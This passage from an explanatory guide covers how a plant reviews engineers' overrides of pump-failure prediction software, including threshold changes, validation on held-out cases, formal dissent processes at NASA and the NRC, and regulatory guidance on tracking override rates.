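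| Changed threshold | The estimates are sound but the cut-off doesn't match the costs | Recommend removal above 2%, not 10% | The plant removes more healthy pumps |
| Changed aim | The model predicts the wrong thing | Predict releases of hot liquid instead of bearing failures | The model needs new data, often on rarer events |
| No change, better training | The model was right, or the overrides add only noise | Play engineers recordings of normal restarts | The plant may dismiss a rare but correct objection |

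The plant needs both the new input and the lower threshold. If settling time is independent of what the software already measures, a long settling time raises this pump's chance of failure from 1% to about 4.8%. That is close to the engineer's estimate but still below the supplier's threshold of 10%, so adding the input alone would not have changed the recommendation. If the reviewer had recorded only one source of disagreement, the plant might have made only one of the changes.

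Narrowing the range is the quickest revision because it requires no new model. The plant can do it today and lift the restriction once the new version has passed its checks.

### 7. Check the revision on other cases

After a dramatic case, people want a model that would have caught it. Revising the model to fit that case risks overfitting, where a model matches the details of the cases used to build it but predicts new ones badly. A rule such as "remove any 14-year-old pump that rumbles when the water is at 31 °C" fits Monday's pump but may be useless for every other pump.

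Searching for an explanation afterwards makes this worse. Suppose the analysts had 40 unrelated measurements of each of the 12 pumps. The suspect pump would have a 2-in-12 probability of being the highest or lowest on any one of them, so it would stand out on about seven by chance alone, and each could look like the cause. Settling time is more credible than those seven because the engineer mentioned the restart before anyone looked at the data.

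But the analysts chose the 30-second cut-off from the data, so they need to check it against the 1,000 cases they set aside. Of those pumps, 20 failed. Settling time was over 30 seconds for seven of the 20 (35%) and for 98 of the other 980 (10%), so a long settling time was 3.5 times as common in pumps that failed as in those that didn't, down from five times in the first set of cases. Such a drop is normal when people choose a cut-off to fit their first set. With the smaller ratio, the chance that Monday's pump would fail is about 3.4%, which is still high enough to justify removing it.

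The plant should then compare the old and new versions on equal terms. If it could remove only 50 pumps, choosing those the old version rated riskiest would catch five of the 20 failures, and choosing those the new version rated riskiest would catch nine. Of the six failures that only one version catches, the new version catches five. If the two were equally good, the new one would do at least this well by chance about 11% of the time. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, so the plant should keep running both versions on new cases.

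The lower threshold needs a separate check. The new version rates 150 of the 1,000 pumps between 2% and 10%, and nine of them failed. Removing all 150 would have cost $3 million and avoided about $9 million in failures, minus the cost of any added risk from the standby pumps.

These figures may understate the value of settling time, because the company's engineers may already have removed some of the worst-sounding pumps.

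### 8. Report back to the engineer

The engineer should hear what the review found and what changed. In this case, the noise was real, the grout had cracked, and the software will get a new input and a lower threshold. The plant repaired the baseplate before putting the pump back into service, so nobody will know whether the pump would have failed. The engineer should get an equally full answer if a reported noise turns out to be harmless.

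VBA dropped its procedures for reviewing overrides in 2019, after finding the process inefficient and most overrides correct. Some staff told the inspectors that they believed their overrides were accurate because they had heard nothing about them. One office had over 15,000 overrides waiting for review. In April 2026, VBA agreed to restore reviews with individual feedback.

### When the engineer still objects

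Suppose a manager orders the pump back into service before anyone has looked at the grout. An engineer who thinks this is dangerous needs a way to reach someone above the manager.

*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) defines a Formal Dissent at NASA as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone thinks is against NASA's interests and important enough for higher management to review promptly. Both sides first agree on what they disagree about, then set out the risks as they see them. If they can't resolve the disagreement, the dissenter can appeal level by level, up to the NASA Administrator. The case goes through engineering or safety staff whose funding and reporting lines are independent of the project. NASA developed this arrangement in response to the Columbia investigation.

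NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of slides, excludes disagreements of the kind "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it". That probably describes most engineers who disagree with software about a pump, so a dissent process can't replace an ordinary log. Hyde and colleagues also expect the dissenter to bring a well-supported argument, which is reasonable in a dispute about an analysis but hard for someone whose only evidence is a noise. That person should be able to ask for an interview or a measurement without first proving that the pump is unsafe.

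NASA forbids retribution against dissenters, but that doesn't guarantee them a fair hearing. In 2024, thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner spacecraft as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and people argued over how to bring them home. Witnesses later told investigators about yelling in meetings, safety engineers being berated on muted microphones and a climate in which dissenting views were ignored, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Starliner eventually returned without the crew.

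Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff can disagree formally by refusing to concur with a document awaiting approval or by filing a "differing professional opinion" against an agency position. NRC (2014) counted 28 such opinions since 2004, or two to three a year, and concluded that the process was sound. But Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes an internal survey in which 75% of participants said they had received poor performance reviews after formally objecting. The survey can't show that the objections caused the poor reviews, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

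The agency-wide surveys are better evidence because nearly 80% of staff typically responded. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that in 2015 only 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone who had met a negative reaction in the past year for raising a differing view. Lochbaum wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the agency, but the figures come from the agency's own study. That study also found that five reports of reprisal may have occurred in three years. The percentages for people who had filed opinions are much weaker evidence because, by Lochbaum's calculation, about nine of them answered in 2013 and perhaps only one in 2016.

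Two or three opinions a year could mean that staff rarely disagree strongly, that managers settle most disputes earlier, or that staff are afraid to file. Both routes were still open in September 2026, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter in which two senior members of Congress asked for every objection that staff had filed through either route about the agency's current overhaul of its rules.

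### What an override rate can show

A plant that logs its overrides can also look for patterns across many cases. In 2011, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve told US banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how well the overrides performed, in guidance usually known as SR 11-7 (OCC, 2011). According to the guidance, frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, are often a sign that the model needs revision or redevelopment.

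If overrides consistently improve on a model's recommendations, that is good evidence of a fault in the model. Frequent overrides are much weaker evidence. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, a study of the risk tool used in US federal probation, found that nearly all overrides raised a person's risk level and that they made the tool's predictions worse. The officers may have been considering how serious a new crime would be as well as how likely it was, in which case their aim differed from the tool's. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Those rates indicate a problem, but it could lie with either the alerts or the clinicians.

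The regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has no passage on overrides, but it keeps the more general advice to listen to model users, compare predictions with outcomes, and consider changing a model that is persistently wrong. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, and supervisors will not criticize banks merely for not following it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. Some regulators elsewhere have been more specific. For example, the Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks to identify overrides and track their performance separately.

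The 2011 principle is still sensible as a reason to investigate, but it becomes harmful if a manager turns the override rate into a target. Suppose engineers override 70 of every 1,000 recommendations and the manager sets a limit of 3%. The engineers must give up 40 overrides, and will probably start with those that are hardest to explain, including any based on tacit knowledge. If all 40 are removals and one in ten would have prevented a failure, the plant saves $800,000 on removals but loses $4 million in failures. Engineers could also meet the target by quietly changing the software's inputs. Either way, the recorded rate falls to 3%, just as it would if the model had improved.

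Nobody seems to have measured this effect among engineers, but the incentive is clear. A minimum override rate, meant to encourage independent thinking, would create the opposite problem, because people would override sound recommendations to reach it.

Even an honest count of overrides can include some that didn't make it into the final decision. The inspectors at VBA had to exclude almost a tenth of the recorded overrides because they couldn't confirm them in the final decisions. Some staff had overridden the software and then changed their minds.

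A plant can still use the override rate to decide when to investigate. If engineers normally override 70 of 1,000 recommendations a month, chance alone will usually keep the figure between about 54 and 86. If they override 100, the plant should find out what has changed, such as a software update, a new crew or warmer water. It should investigate a month with 40 overrides just as carefully, because the engineers may have stopped objecting.
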